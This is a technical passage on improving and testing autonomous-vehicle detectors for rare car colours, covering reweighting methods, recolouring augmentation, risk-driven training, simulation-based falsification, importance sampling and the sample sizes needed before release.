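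Focal loss reduces the influence of examples that the network already handles confidently. With γ = 2, an example with c = 0.98 keeps only 0.04 percent of its loss, while one with c = 0.5 keeps 25 percent. If every rare car had a loss of 0.70 and every common car 0.02 before this reduction, the rare cars would supply 99.6 percent of the total after it.

Real losses vary within each group, which changes the result. Suppose 2.5 percent of the common cars also have a loss of 0.70 and the rest have almost none, so that their average is still 0.02. The rare cars then supply only 29 percent of the total loss, barely more than their share without focal weighting. Focal loss gives more weight to all hard examples, including cars behind hedges and cars with faulty labels as well as cars of unfamiliar colours.

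Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, trains the network to minimise max(L₁, …, L_G), where L_g is the average loss of group g. After every step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by e^(h·L_g), where h is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If the rare group has a loss of 0.70, the common group has a loss of 0.02 and h = 0.1, the rare group's weight relative to the common group's grows by about 7 percent per step. After 50 steps it would be about 30 times as large if the losses stayed the same. The weights stop shifting as the losses converge. Group DRO suits a team that wants a minimum level of performance for every group, but it can also use much of the network's capacity on a group that is hard for reasons training cannot fix, such as black cars that return too little laser light.

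*DatasetEquity*, by Shrivastava, Zhang and colleagues, avoids group labels by clustering images that look similar. A pretrained network converts each front-camera image into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups the vectors. The formula for an image's weight uses s, the size of the image's cluster divided by the size of the largest cluster. With η = 1 and γ = 5, images in the largest cluster get a weight of 0.5 and images in very small clusters get a weight close to 1, so no image counts more than twice as much as another.

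On the KITTI test set, this roughly tripled the 3D average precision of the detector DD3D for cyclists, from 1.52 to 4.61 percent at the middle level of difficulty, but lowered it for cars from 16.34 to 14.76 percent. On nuScenes, a larger dataset, two other detectors gained only about 1 percent in mean average precision. Because the clusters describe whole images, an image of a pink car on an ordinary street would probably fall into the same cluster as other street scenes and get no extra weight. To single out the pink car, an engineer would have to cluster individual cars, using features that retain colour.

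### Memorising a few examples

A heavy weight can make a network fit its few rare training examples without learning to detect new ones. If 67 of 100,000 training cars are pink, and the pink cars have the same total weight as all the rest, each pink car counts as much as about 1,490 others. A large network could learn to recognise those 67 cars by their number plates, stickers or parking places. Their training loss would then be close to zero, so increasing their weight further would have little effect.

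Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that large networks trained with group DRO could fit all of the training data, so the training loss vanished even for the worst group. The networks still did badly on new examples from some groups. Stopping training early, or penalising large parameter values more strongly, limited this fit. With either measure, group DRO improved accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy remained high. These were classification tasks, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a driving detector.

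Repeated frames make memorising harder to notice. If the vehicle filmed each of the 67 pink cars in 50 frames, the dataset contains 3,350 boxes around pink cars but only 67 different pink cars. If frames of the same car appear in both the training set and the test set, the test will measure how well the network has memorised that car.

More varied examples address the cause more directly than weights do. *VERIA* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that pasting copies of rare objects into new scenes adds little fine-grained variety. Its method generates new objects with matching camera and lidar data, then checks their appearance and geometry. The paper reports better detection of rare classes on two driving datasets. *FOMO-3D* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses what other models learned from large general collections of images. Its detector takes information about object types and distances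 from two such models, and the paper reports large gains for rare classes such as construction workers. For pink cars, a general image model may be useful simply because its training images include many more of them than any driving fleet has recorded.

### A rare colour in autonomous racing

In *A Scenario-Based Functional Testing Approach to Improving DNN Performance*, Zhu, Tran and colleagues ran a small, direct test of adding examples of a rare colour by retraining a cone detector for autonomous racing. In Formula Student races, blue and yellow cones mark the sides of the track and orange cones mark features such as the finish line. The detector's training set contained 4,738 cones, of which only 65 were orange.

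The researchers first retrained the detector on images with artificial rain, fog, glare and other effects. This raised its overall mean average precision by 1.6 percentage points but slightly lowered the results for motion blur and water on the lens. They discovered the colour problem only when they inspected the remaining errors and noticed many orange cones among them. Separate scores for each colour confirmed that the detector was weaker on orange cones.

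To correct it, they changed the blue pixels inside the boxes of blue cones to orange. They retrained the existing detector on these images, adding a random 10 percent of the original training data so that it would not forget what it had learned. Average precision for orange cones rose from 50.05 to 65.84 percent. It peaked when the recoloured images amounted to 30 percent of the original training data, and fell with larger amounts. A version retrained on 145 new photographs of real orange cones did less well.

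This is good evidence that recolouring can help, but the researchers chose the best amount of recolouring on the same test images they used to measure the gain, so the 65.84 percent is probably somewhat optimistic. The test set had only 96 orange cones before the researchers added altered copies. The racing detector also had to name each cone's colour, whereas a detector that must recognise pink cars needs to learn that colour does not matter. To teach this, an engineer could recolour cars at random in many colours and keep the label "car".

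### Training on the errors that cause collisions

The methods described so far use rarity or difficulty to decide which examples matter. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022) calculate how much each perception error increases the risk of an accident, and use the result in training.

They simulate the controller together with a simple statistical model of the perception system's errors. For a situation s and an error ε, the risk ρ(s, ε) is the future cost of making that error now, given that the controller reacts to it and later errors follow the model. A setting α determines how pessimistic the calculation is. With α = 0, the risk is the average cost, and with α = 0.9 it is the average over the worst 10 percent of outcomes. The program calculates these costs backwards from the end of an encounter.

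To illustrate the calculation with a simplified example, suppose one detection is enough to make the ego vehicle brake for a stopped car, and the network has a recall of 50 percent in each frame. The table shows how much a miss in the current frame raises the probability of a collision, depending on how many later frames would still leave time to brake.

| Later chances to detect the car in time | Misses independent | 90% chance that a miss follows a miss |
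|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Already too late to brake | 0 | 0 |

If misses are independent from frame to frame, the risk is concentrated in the last few frames before it is too late to brake, but earlier frames also matter if misses persist. The frame in the last row gets no extra weight because the vehicle will hit the car whether or not the network detects it.

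Corso and colleagues use the risk in two ways. They add it to the ordinary loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ·ρ(s, ε),

where λ sets its importance. A detector outputs a confidence c, so they replace ρ with c·ρ(s, detected) + (1 − c)·ρ(s, missed). Training then pushes the confidence up most strongly where a miss would do the most additional harm. They also generate more training images of situations in which the worst possible error carries a much higher risk than no error.

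Their main test was a camera system that detects other aircraft so that a controller can make its own aircraft climb or descend to avoid them. They trained a YOLOv5 detector on 10,000 images from a flight simulator and ran 1,000 simulated encounters, all of which would have ended in a near mid-air collision without evasive action. Changing the loss alone helped slightly. Choosing the training images by risk reduced near collisions by 33 percent, and both changes together reduced them by 37 percent. On images with aircraft placed at random, precision rose only from 0.78 to 0.79 and recall from 0.38 to 0.39, so a team comparing only these average scores would have missed the improvement.

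The principle should carry over to cars. A driving team could simulate its planner, find the distances and speeds at which a detection matters most, and collect or generate images of those situations. The car's colour would not affect the risk, so pink and white cars in the same position would get equal weight. If the team has separate evidence that the network misses pink cars, it could generate images of pink cars in the high-risk positions.

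The 37 percent figure does not carry over to driving. The simulated aircraft flew in straight lines, nearly head-on, and the controller received the other aircraft's exact position and speed once the camera had detected it. A car must estimate position and speed for many road users at once. Corso and colleagues also assume that errors depend only on the current situation, and acknowledge that this excludes perception systems that combine several frames, such as trackers. A driving version would have to record how long the network has already missed an object, or it would use the second column of the table where the third is correct.

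### Favouring boxes that are too close

An error in a detected object's position can also be dangerous. If the network places a stopped car a metre too far away, the ego vehicle brakes too late, whereas placing it a metre too close usually only makes the ride a little less comfortable. Intersection over union (IoU) gives both errors the same score. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fine-tune detectors with ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), a variant that gives more weight to the parts of the real object nearest the ego vehicle.

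A point at distance r on an object whose centre is at distance r₀ gets the weight (r₀/r)^α. For a predicted box P and a true box G seen from above,

EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) / (W(G) + area(P) − area(P ∩ G)),

where W is the weighted area. Consider only the length of a car that extends from 8 to 12 metres ahead. Boxes from 7 to 11 metres and from 9 to 13 metres both have an ordinary score of 3/5 = 0.60. With α = 2, the closer box scores 0.66 and the farther one 0.54, so training favours the safer error.

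Liao and colleagues added this measure to the loss of SparseDrive, an end-to-end model that still detects objects, and averaged the results over ten training runs. With α = 4, the share of cases in which the planned path collided with another road user fell by 30 percent, from 0.111 to 0.078 percent. The overall detection score also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5 percent. The test was only open-loop, on recorded nuScenes drives. Collisions were very rare in both versions, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference.

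The method does little for a car that the network misses completely, because there is no predicted box to move closer to the car's true position. It also treats all colours alike. A team would use it to reduce position errors, but would still need other training changes if the network persistently missed pink cars.

### A separate network for rare objects

Retraining changes the network for every object. Adding a second network for rare objects can avoid this. Waymo's patent *Rare Instance Classifiers* (Lo, Ogale and Gao, 2021) describes two networks that process the same image. The common network is trained on all kinds of objects, and the rare network is trained on unusual objects or on images that the common network got wrong. The rare network also outputs a rarity score, which estimates how likely the common network is to be wrong.

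In the patent's example, a sign reading "BUMP" resembles a stop sign. The common network gives "stop sign" a score of 0.63 and the rare network gives it 0.23. The rarity score is 0.85, above the threshold of 0.75, so the system relies more on the rare network and lowers the final score to 0.34. For a real stop sign, the networks give 0.84 and 0.64, the rarity score is 0.24, and the final score is 0.80. The patent also allows the system to use only one network's score, average the two, or train a third network to combine them.

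An engineer can add the rare network without retraining the common one, so the common network's own accuracy does not change. But the whole system can get worse if the rarity score is wrong. Suppose 1 percent of objects are rare, and the rare network flags 90 percent of them but also 2 percent of ordinary objects. About two thirds of the flagged objects are then ordinary, and the system relies on a network trained mostly on unusual objects to handle them.

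The design also classifies objects, and in some versions a detector must first find them. It could correct an ambulance labelled as a truck, but would not recover a pink car that this detector missed. The patent does not show that Waymo's vehicles use the design or that it works. *SemLT3D* (2026) builds a similar division into a single detector, sending each candidate object to specialised parts of the network according to its meaning. That might help with strollers or emergency vehicles, but a pink car has the same meaning as a grey one and would probably go to the same part.

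### False detections and forgetting

Penalising misses heavily in training can make a network report cars that are not there. If most pink objects in its training images are cars, it may start to detect pink shop signs as cars. Corso and colleagues count false detections only as a loss of efficiency, because an unnecessary climb did not cause a collision in their model. On the road, sudden braking for a false object can cause the vehicle behind to hit the ego vehicle.

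The earlier example had one collision with a rare-coloured car per 200,000 km. Suppose retraining prevents these collisions but adds one needless hard-braking event every 10,000 km. The vehicle then brakes needlessly 20 more times for each collision it avoids. If more than one in 20 of these events led to a rear-end collision, total collisions would rise. The proportion depends on traffic and on how hard the vehicle brakes, so a team has to estimate it for its own roads.

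Retraining can also reduce accuracy on common cars, as happened with DatasetEquity on KITTI. Even a small loss matters because there are so many common cars. If a colour makes up 1 percent of cars, a 0.4-point drop in recall on all other cars loses about as many detections as a 40-point gain on that colour adds.

Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, tested four successive detectors from the racing team to measure the effect of repeated retraining. They added artificial weather and lighting effects to 100 track images, increased the strength in steps of 2.5 percent and recorded the strength at which each detector first failed. The original detector failed at 83.9 percent of full strength, averaged over seven effects. After training with artificial weather and recoloured orange cones, the average rose to 89.6 percent.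 Two further rounds of training, one with real images of bad conditions, lowered it slightly.

The average includes both gains and losses. For sun glare, the figure rose from 65 to 92.5 percent after the first retraining. For snow, the original detector reached 72.4 percent and the best retrained one only 69.7 percent. Pettersen and Zhu suggest that the detectors may have forgotten part of what they had learned. However, Zhu and colleagues do not list snow among their artificial effects, so at least the earlier retraining may not have covered it. With only 100 images and one training run per version, a drop of 2.7 points could also be chance. Pettersen and Zhu also counted only the best-recognised object in each image, so a detector could miss most of the cones in an image without failing the test. The results justify checking every condition after retraining, but they do not establish how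 much forgetting to expect.

### Checks after retraining

The team should first test the new network on rare-coloured cars that were not in the training data, keeping all frames of each car in either the training set or the test set. If recall is 99 percent on the training cars and 70 percent on the unseen cars, the network has probably memorised its examples, and giving those examples more weight will not help. The team should then repeat the test with recoloured pairs of the same car. If colour was the cause, the difference between the grey and pink versions should shrink, while results for the silver control versions should stay about the same.

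To find out whether the rare examples caused the improvement, the team can train a comparison network with the same number of additional ordinary cars. Repeating the training from different random starting points will show how much the results vary when the data stay the same. The team should choose the weights on one set of images and measure the final result on another.

The team should run the old and new networks on the same images of common cars. Suppose the new network misses 60 of 10,000 common cars that the old one found, and finds 20 that the old one missed. The net loss of 40 cars is unlikely to be chance, by the same calculation as for the recoloured pairs. It is also a loss of 0.4 percentage points, enough to cancel a 40-point gain on a colour that makes up 1 percent of cars. The team should repeat the comparison for each vehicle type, weather condition and lighting level, because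 the average could hide a decline like the one in snow.

Retraining may also shift all the confidence scores. If they rise, recall at the old threshold of 0.5 will improve even if the network is no better at telling cars from background. The team should therefore adjust the threshold until the old and retrained networks produce the same number of false detections per kilometre, and then compare recall. It should count the false objects in the ego vehicle's lane that last long enough for the tracker to confirm them, and include recordings with pink signs, advertising panels on vans and other coloured surfaces that are not cars.

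Finally, the team should repeat the count by encounter, recording the longest run of missed frames and how much braking is still required when the tracker confirms the car. If frame recall on the rare colour has risen from 50 to 80 percent but the network still misses one car in five throughout the approach, retraining has removed only part of the collision risk.

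## Testing the whole driving system in simulation

Retraining may raise recall on a rare colour without making the vehicle brake any earlier. An engineer can check the braking in a closed-loop simulation that renders camera images for the network. The engineer can also put a pink car in the ego vehicle's lane in every run, whereas a real vehicle would almost never encounter one there.

### Varying car colour with the detector in the loop

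Researchers at Toyota and Arizona State University tested car colour in this way in *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, using their tool Sim-ATAV. They connected the detector SqueezeDet to a simple driving program in the robot simulator Webots. The program received only camera images and estimated each object's position from its bounding box. It kept a constant throttle until it predicted a collision, then braked as hard as it could and also steered away if the collision was very close.

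In the test scene, the ego vehicle drives along a one-way street with parked cars on both sides. One car has stopped for two people at a crossing. Another pedestrian steps out between two parked cars, crosses in front of the ego vehicle and then turns back. The researchers varied 16 parameters:

| What varied | Parameters | Values of each |
|---|---|---|
| Colours of five cars | 5 | 5 |
| Models of the same five cars | 5 | 5 |
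| Colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers | 2 | 5 |
| Fog | 1 | 2 |
| Ego vehicle's starting position, one parked car's position, pedestrian's speed | 3 | 4 |

These values allow 5¹² × 2 × 4³ combinations, or about 31 billion. A later version of the tool took about 40 seconds per run, so running them all would take about 40,000 years. A covering array of 47 tests contains all 2,562 possible pairs of values and would take about half an hour.

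The five colours were red, green, blue, white and black, so the experiment did not test pink. Adding pink would not make the array much larger. The minimum size for pairwise coverage is the product of the lengths of the two longest lists of values, which would rise from 25 to 36.

### Searching for the edge of a collision

A verdict of "collision" or "no collision" gives a search program very little information, because it is the same for a miss by 10 centimetres and a miss by 10 metres. Sim-ATAV therefore calculates a robustness value for each run, which is the signed distance from violating a safety requirement. The value is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not. For example, if the requirement is that the gap to the car ahead stays above zero, and the smallest gap during the run is 1.5 metres, the robustness is 1.5.

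Sim-ATAV requires that the ego vehicle not hit anything while it is moving. A large negative value means a high-speed collision, and a value near zero means a very slow collision or a narrow escape. High-speed collisions were easy to find with such a simple driving program, so Sim-ATAV searched for values near zero to find situations the vehicle could only just handle.

The search method, simulated annealing, starts from one run and makes small changes to its numerical settings. If the new run is closer to the target, the search continues from that run. If it is worse by d, the search still accepts it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a setting that falls over time. With d = 0.5, the probability is 61 percent at T = 1 and 0.7 percent at T = 0.1. Accepting some worse runs early helps the search escape a region where every small change produces a worse run.

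The researchers ran the 47 tests in the array, then used 153 more runs to search from the most promising ones. They repeated this 20 times. On average, their search came closer to the boundary than a random search from the same starting points, which did better than 200 completely random runs.

In one run from the array, the detector failed on a white car ahead, but the ego vehicle steered round it and did not crash. The search then kept all the colours, the car models and the fog setting the same, and varied only the two starting positions and the pedestrian's walking speed. It found a run in which the detector failed on the white car again and the ego vehicle drove into the back of it. A team that recorded only collisions would have passed the first run, so teams should also record how long each relevant car goes undetected.

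The example does not show that white paint caused the failure, because the researchers did not repeat the run with the car in another colour. The vehicle also had no second sensor that might have detected the car.

### Adding lidar and radar

In *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, the researchers added simulated lidar and radar and wrote separate requirements for the sensors and for the whole vehicle. One requires a sensor to detect a visible object within a set time. Another forbids a collision shortly after a period in which a sensor missed a visible object or badly misjudged its position. This helps separate perception failures from collisions with other causes, such as a car that cuts in too late for anyone to stop.

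Their first scenario still used only the camera. A pedestrian walks out from in front of a parked car, and the program varies the car's model and colour, the pedestrian's clothing and the speeds. Each colour consists of three numbers for red, green and blue, so the search could in principle reach pink. The researchers ran a covering array of 195 tests, followed by 300 further runs for each requirement:

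| Requirement | Violations among 195 tests | Further violations found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | 67 | 5 |
| Visible objects detected in time | 65 | 8 |
| No collision soon after a sensor fault | 67 | 12 |

A run can violate the last requirement only if it contains a collision, and the counts are equal, so all 67 collisions in the array probably followed a camera fault. According to the paper, such a sequence does not prove that the fault caused the collision. The ego vehicle's initial speed ranged from 10 to 30 m/s, and the vehicle was 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. To stop in time from 30 m/s, a vehicle that starts braking at that moment must decelerate at 10.7 m/s², which is more than tyres can usually provide. Some of the collisions may therefore have been unavoidable by the time the pedestrian was in the vehicle's path.

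In another scenario, the ego vehicle had a camera, lidar and radar and was turning left when an oncoming car ran a red light. Its perception software took an object's type from the camera if the camera recognised it, and the object's position from the lidar or radar if either had found it. The search needed 58 simulations to find a collision that followed a sensor fault. The software misjudged the oncoming car's position, so the ego vehicle predicted no collision until it was too late to stop. Even with several sensors, the way the software combines their data still needs testing.

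The researchers also searched for unnecessary braking, which matters because retraining a network to miss fewer pink cars may also make it report more false ones. After 232 simulations, the search found a run in which the ego vehicle braked hard and released the brakes three times within half a second, although no collision was likely.

### Estimating how often a rare failure occurs

These searches can find collisions, but they do not measure how likely a collision is, because they are designed to pick dangerous runs. The simplest way to measure that probability is to draw runs at random and count the collisions. With N runs and a collision probability of μ, the relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(Nμ). If μ is one in a million, an estimate accurate to 10 percent takes 100 million runs.

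Importance sampling makes a failure more common in simulation, then corrects the estimate for the increase. Suppose a collision occurs if the detector misses a car in six consecutive frames, and it misses each frame independently with probability 0.1. The true collision probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If an engineer raises the miss rate in the simulation to 0.5, one run in 64 ends in a collision on average. Each collision is then counted as (0.1/0.5)⁶ = 0.000064 of a collision. The expected average over all runs is 0.000064/64, which equals the true probability of one in a million, and 6,400 runs are enough to estimate it with an accuracy of about 10 percent.

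The method works well only if the simulated failures resemble those most likely to happen in reality. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) demonstrates this with an automatic braking system in the CARLA simulator. The ego vehicle follows 15 metres behind another car at 70 km/h until the car in front brakes abruptly. The ego vehicle brakes hard if it detects an obstacle within 10 metres. A distance of less than 2 metres from the windscreen camera to the car in front counts as a crash.

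They used a perception error model, a statistical model that reproduces a detector's mistakes, instead of running a detector on CARLA's images, which look quite different from photographs. To build it, they ran the detector YOLOv3 on real images from KITTI and trained a small network to predict, from an obstacle's type, position, rotation and degree of occlusion, how likely YOLOv3 was to detect it.

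Their adaptive method learns how far to lower the detection rate at each distance. It runs 100 simulations, adjusts the rates to favour the runs that came closest to a crash, and repeats this ten times. It then uses 100 further simulations for the estimate. The table compares it with plain random simulation and with a simpler form of importance sampling that detects the car in half of the frames at every distance:

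| Method | Simulations for the estimate | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random simulation | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection rate fixed at 50% | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Detection rate fixed at 50% | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive method | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The fixed rate produced the largest share of crashes but a far lower estimate. It made the detector miss the car even at distances where a miss had no effect on the outcome. Those misses make a run extremely improbable, so a crash in that run adds almost nothing to the estimate. The adaptive method left the detection rate between 98 and 99.9 percent at safe distances and lowered it only where failing to brake would cause a crash.

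Innes and Ramamoorthy could not check the estimate against the true value, because plain simulation would have taken far too many runs. The standard error of 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ is also nearly as large as the estimate. But the perception error model is a much greater source of uncertainty.

### When an error model removes the failure

Innes and Ramamoorthy's model draws each frame's result separately. A miss in one frame does not make a miss in the next more likely, unless the car's position or another input has changed. Colour is not among the inputs. The model therefore could not reproduce a real detector's persistent failure to detect some pink cars. If the detector persistently missed half of all pink cars, and one car in 1,490 were pink, the probability of a crash would be at least 1 in 2,980, about 70 billion times the estimate.

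There is some evidence that the model's inputs omit important factors that affect detection. Given one obstacle that YOLOv3 detected and one that it missed, the model assigned a higher detection probability to the detected one about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that time of day, weather and reflections also affect detection.

In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) used a model in which misses can persist. They replayed recorded sensor data from nuScenes through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with the annotated objects. They divided the area around the vehicle into cells 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide. For each cell, at each of four visibility levels, they estimated how often a detection was followed by another detection, and a miss by another miss. The model also adds random errors to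 the distance and direction of every detected object.

They then ran Apollo's planner with this model in three scenarios, 500 times each. With a model of the camera alone, the ego vehicle came within a metre of the obstacle in 99.2 percent of the runs with a crossing pedestrian and 61.6 percent of those with a slower vehicle ahead. With lidar, or with all the sensors together, it never came that close. Comparing detection rates would not have revealed this difference, because the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar model did. But the camera model placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that the planner did not recognise the danger.

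Persistence alone does not preserve a failure on a rare colour, because the model still combines data from all cars. Suppose a detector never detects 1 percent of cars and misses the others in 1 percent of frames, at random. Over all cars, it misses 1.99 percent of frames, and a miss follows a miss 51 percent of the time. The table shows what different models, each fitted to this detector, predict for the 27 frames in which the ego vehicle could still brake in time:

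| Error model | Cars missed in all 27 frames |
|---|---|
| Independent misses, all cars combined | about 1 in 10⁴⁶ |
| Misses that can persist, all cars combined | about 4 in 10 billion |
| Separate miss rates for the two groups of cars | 1 in 100 |

Only the model with separate rates gives the right answer. A team that knows which attribute causes the misses can add it to the model's inputs. Piazzoni and colleagues name colour and material among the factors that may affect perception, although their own model uses neither. If the team doesn't know the cause, it can decide at the start of each simulated encounter whether the car belongs to the group that the detector persistently misses, and keep that choice until the encounter ends. The team needs real data to set the size of that group.

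A team can use an error model to simulate what happens when a network misses pink cars, but not to find out whether it misses them. The simulation is fast because it has no images to render. A team could use it to measure how long the network can miss a car at each speed before the planner can no longer drive safely. Piazzoni and colleagues' model generates no false objects, so a team would need another method to study unnecessary braking.

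Error models can also support mathematical guarantees, but these depend on the same assumptions. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition under which the average squared error of a control system, such as one that follows another car, stays within a limit. The model assumes that the system switches at random between states such as "detected" and "missed". If it leaves the "missed" state at an average rate of twice per second, only about one miss in 250 lasts 2.75 seconds or longer. This model does not describe a system that persistently misses a pink car, and a limit on the average error does not rule out individual collisions.

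### Re-rendering real streets

To test the network itself, a simulator has to supply images, and it can generate them from recordings of real drives. *Neuro NCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) used a neural radiance field, a network that learns from a recording how a scene looks from different positions. It can render the street from a place the recording vehicle never occupied and move a recorded car into the ego vehicle's lane.

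In each cycle, the simulator renders the camera images, the driving model plans a path, a controller converts the path into steering and acceleration, and a simple vehicle model calculates the new position. The researchers built their scenarios from 14 nuScenes recordings, modelled them on Euro NCAP's crash-avoidance tests, and ran each one 100 times with small random changes. In every run, the ego vehicle would hit another car after about four seconds if it kept its speed and steering. The other car was stopped in the ego vehicle's lane, approaching in that lane or crossing from the side.

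They tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, which also output the objects they detect. They tested each model's original plan and a version that an optimiser had moved away from detected obstacles. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that used the models' detections and braked for any object less than two seconds ahead. The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision:

| Source of the plan | Stopped car | Oncoming car | Crossing car |
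|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| UniAD with optimiser | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| VAD with optimiser | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |
| Braking rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Braking rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |

The models usually detected the stopped car. UniAD found it in 97 to 98 percent of cases at distances of 5 to 25 metres, under a lenient criterion that counted a detection if it overlapped the car at all or its centre was within 2 metres. The braking rule worked with the stopped car, which confirms that these detections were good enough to stop for. The rule failed in the other two scenarios partly because braking alone cannot prevent a collision with an oncoming car, although it reduced the speed of impact.

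The same models looked safe in open-loop tests on the original recordings, where 0.21 percent of UniAD's planned paths and 0.11 percent of VAD's led to a collision within three seconds. The contrast with the closed-loop results was early evidence, from images of real streets, that an open-loop score may reveal little about driving in an emergency. However, some of the difference comes from the harder scenes in the closed-loop test, since the original recordings contain no imminent collisions.

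Unrealistic images could also have caused failures, so Ljungbergh and colleagues compared detection on the original and re-rendered recordings. UniAD's detection score barely changed, from 0.490 to 0.489, while VAD's fell from 0.449 to 0.413. The renderer also produced visible errors when an object was very close, and it could not show rain accurately or animate pedestrians. The other car followed a fixed path and did not react to the ego vehicle.

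Newer driving models still need this kind of test. In 2026, Alpamayo-1.5 hit most of the stopped cars in Cercola and colleagues' reconstructions of real drives, while the models that Wang and colleagues compared scored nearly the same on open-loop collision avoidance.

Closed-loop benchmarks are a weak test of colour when the model already fails most runs. If it hits a stopped car in 88 percent of runs, changing the car's colour can hardly increase the number of collisions. An engineer should first check that the vehicle reliably stops for a grey car. Otherwise, similar results for grey and pink cars could mean that the planner responds to neither.

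### A paired test for one rare colour

To measure the effect of pink paint, an engineer runs every simulation twice, once with a grey car and once with a pink one. The car's body shape and position, the road, the light and the traffic stay the same. Both runs also use the same random seeds, the starting numbers for the simulator's random choices, so the sensor noise and small variations in traffic are the same too.

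Two runs with the same seeds can still receive different random numbers. If the ego vehicle brakes later for the pink car, the runs diverge, and the simulator may start using its random numbers in a different order. Giving each vehicle and sensor its own random sequence reduces this problem. The engineer should also run the grey car twice with identical settings. If the two results differ, the simulator or the driving software is not fully repeatable, and the difference between grey and pink has to exceed this variation.

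Most runs should have a stopped car in the ego vehicle's lane, with varied distances, angles, light levels and body shapes. A search like Sim-ATAV's can find situations in which the vehicle only just avoids the grey car. These are useful because even a short delay in detection may change the outcome. But choosing situations by their grey runs biases the comparison, because the vehicle may have avoided the grey car partly by luck and could hit a car of either colour on the next attempt. The engineer should therefore use the search only to choose the situations, then run both colours again with new seeds.

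For every pair, the engineer records whether a collision occurred, how far away the car was when braking began, the longest run of missed frames and the speed of any impact. A difference usually shows up in the distance at which braking begins sooner than in collisions. In an invented example with 400 pairs, the vehicle hits only the pink car in eight pairs and only the grey car in two. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in nine. On average, the vehicle also starts braking 3 metres closer to the pink car than to the grey one. If these differences have a standard deviation of 10 metres, the standard error is 10/√400 = 0.5 metres, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 3-metre average.

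Braking 3 metres later may be harmless if the vehicle normally brakes with room to spare. But if it starts braking 3 metres too late to stop in time, and slows at 6 m/s², it hits the car at √(2 × 6 × 3) = 6 m/s, or about 22 km/h. Runs in which the vehicle never brakes have no braking distance to average, so the engineer must count them separately or the results will omit the worst failures.

Together, these measurements help locate a fault. If the network misses the pink car in more frames but braking starts at the same distance, the tracker or another sensor has compensated. Repeating the paired tests with the lidar switched off would show how much the vehicle depends on it. If the network detects both cars equally early but the vehicle brakes later for the pink one, the fault is probably in how later software uses the detections. For an end-to-end model that doesn't output object detections,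 the engineer can still compare braking and collisions.

The silver control car from the image test is useful here too. After retraining, the team should run the old and new networks on the same pairs. If the gap has narrowed, they should check that this is because the system brakes earlier for the pink car, not because it brakes later for the grey one.

### Rendered paint and real paint

The paired test isolates the effect of the simulated paint, which may not look like real paint in a camera image. Simulators often describe a colour with three numbers, for red, green and blue. Real paint reflects a spectrum of light, and the camera's filters and processing determine the colour in the image. A glossy surface also reflects the sky and nearby buildings, and metallic paint changes in brightness with the viewing angle. A flat pink surface in a simulator could be easier or harder to detect than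 any real pink car.

A simulator that re-renders recordings reproduces real paint more faithfully, but only for cars in those recordings. Ljungbergh and colleagues took the cars they moved into the ego vehicle's path from the recordings, so testing a pink car this way would require a recording of one. An engineer could instead recolour a grey car in every frame before training the renderer, but this could create the same errors as recolouring single images. The close match in UniAD's overall detection score does not show that the renderer reproduces pink cars well, because they are so rare that it could render them badly without changing the average.

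To simulate lidar, the engineer needs each paint's reflectance at the lidar's wavelength, measured at several angles. If the simulator gives every car the same reflectance, the simulated lidar will make up for camera misses equally well whatever the paint, and the test may hide a real danger with dark cars.

A team can check the rendered images against photographs of real cars from the vehicle's own camera, taken at similar distances and in similar light. It should do this for both colours. In this invented example, the figures are recall:

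| Car | Photographs | Rendered images | Loss from rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 96% | 94% | 2 points |
| Pink | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Difference between colours | 6 points | 14 points | 8 points |

The simulation overstates the effect of pink paint by 8 points, although the effect is real. If the team had checked only the grey car, the renderer would have seemed accurate. If photographs of pink cars are too scarce, the team can cover one car in pink vinyl film and photograph it from many positions, though film may reflect light differently from paint. The team could then use the same car for a few physical braking tests in the situations where the simulated vehicle braked latest.

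## Deciding on release and handling failures found on the road

Before release, a team has to decide how many different cars to test, what collision rate to accept and how the vehicle should behave around objects the tests did not include. Some failures will still appear only on the road. In several officially documented cases, the vehicle detected the object but failed at a later step.

### How many cars a test needs

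Suppose a team wants to show that its network persistently misses fewer than 1 percent of cars of one colour. If the true share were exactly 1 percent, n different cars chosen at random would produce no failure with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1.

The team therefore needs to test 299 cars of that colour without a failure. If the colour makes up 1 percent of traffic, the team would have to sample about 29,900 cars at random to find that many. For pink cars at the British rate, it would have to sample about 445,000.

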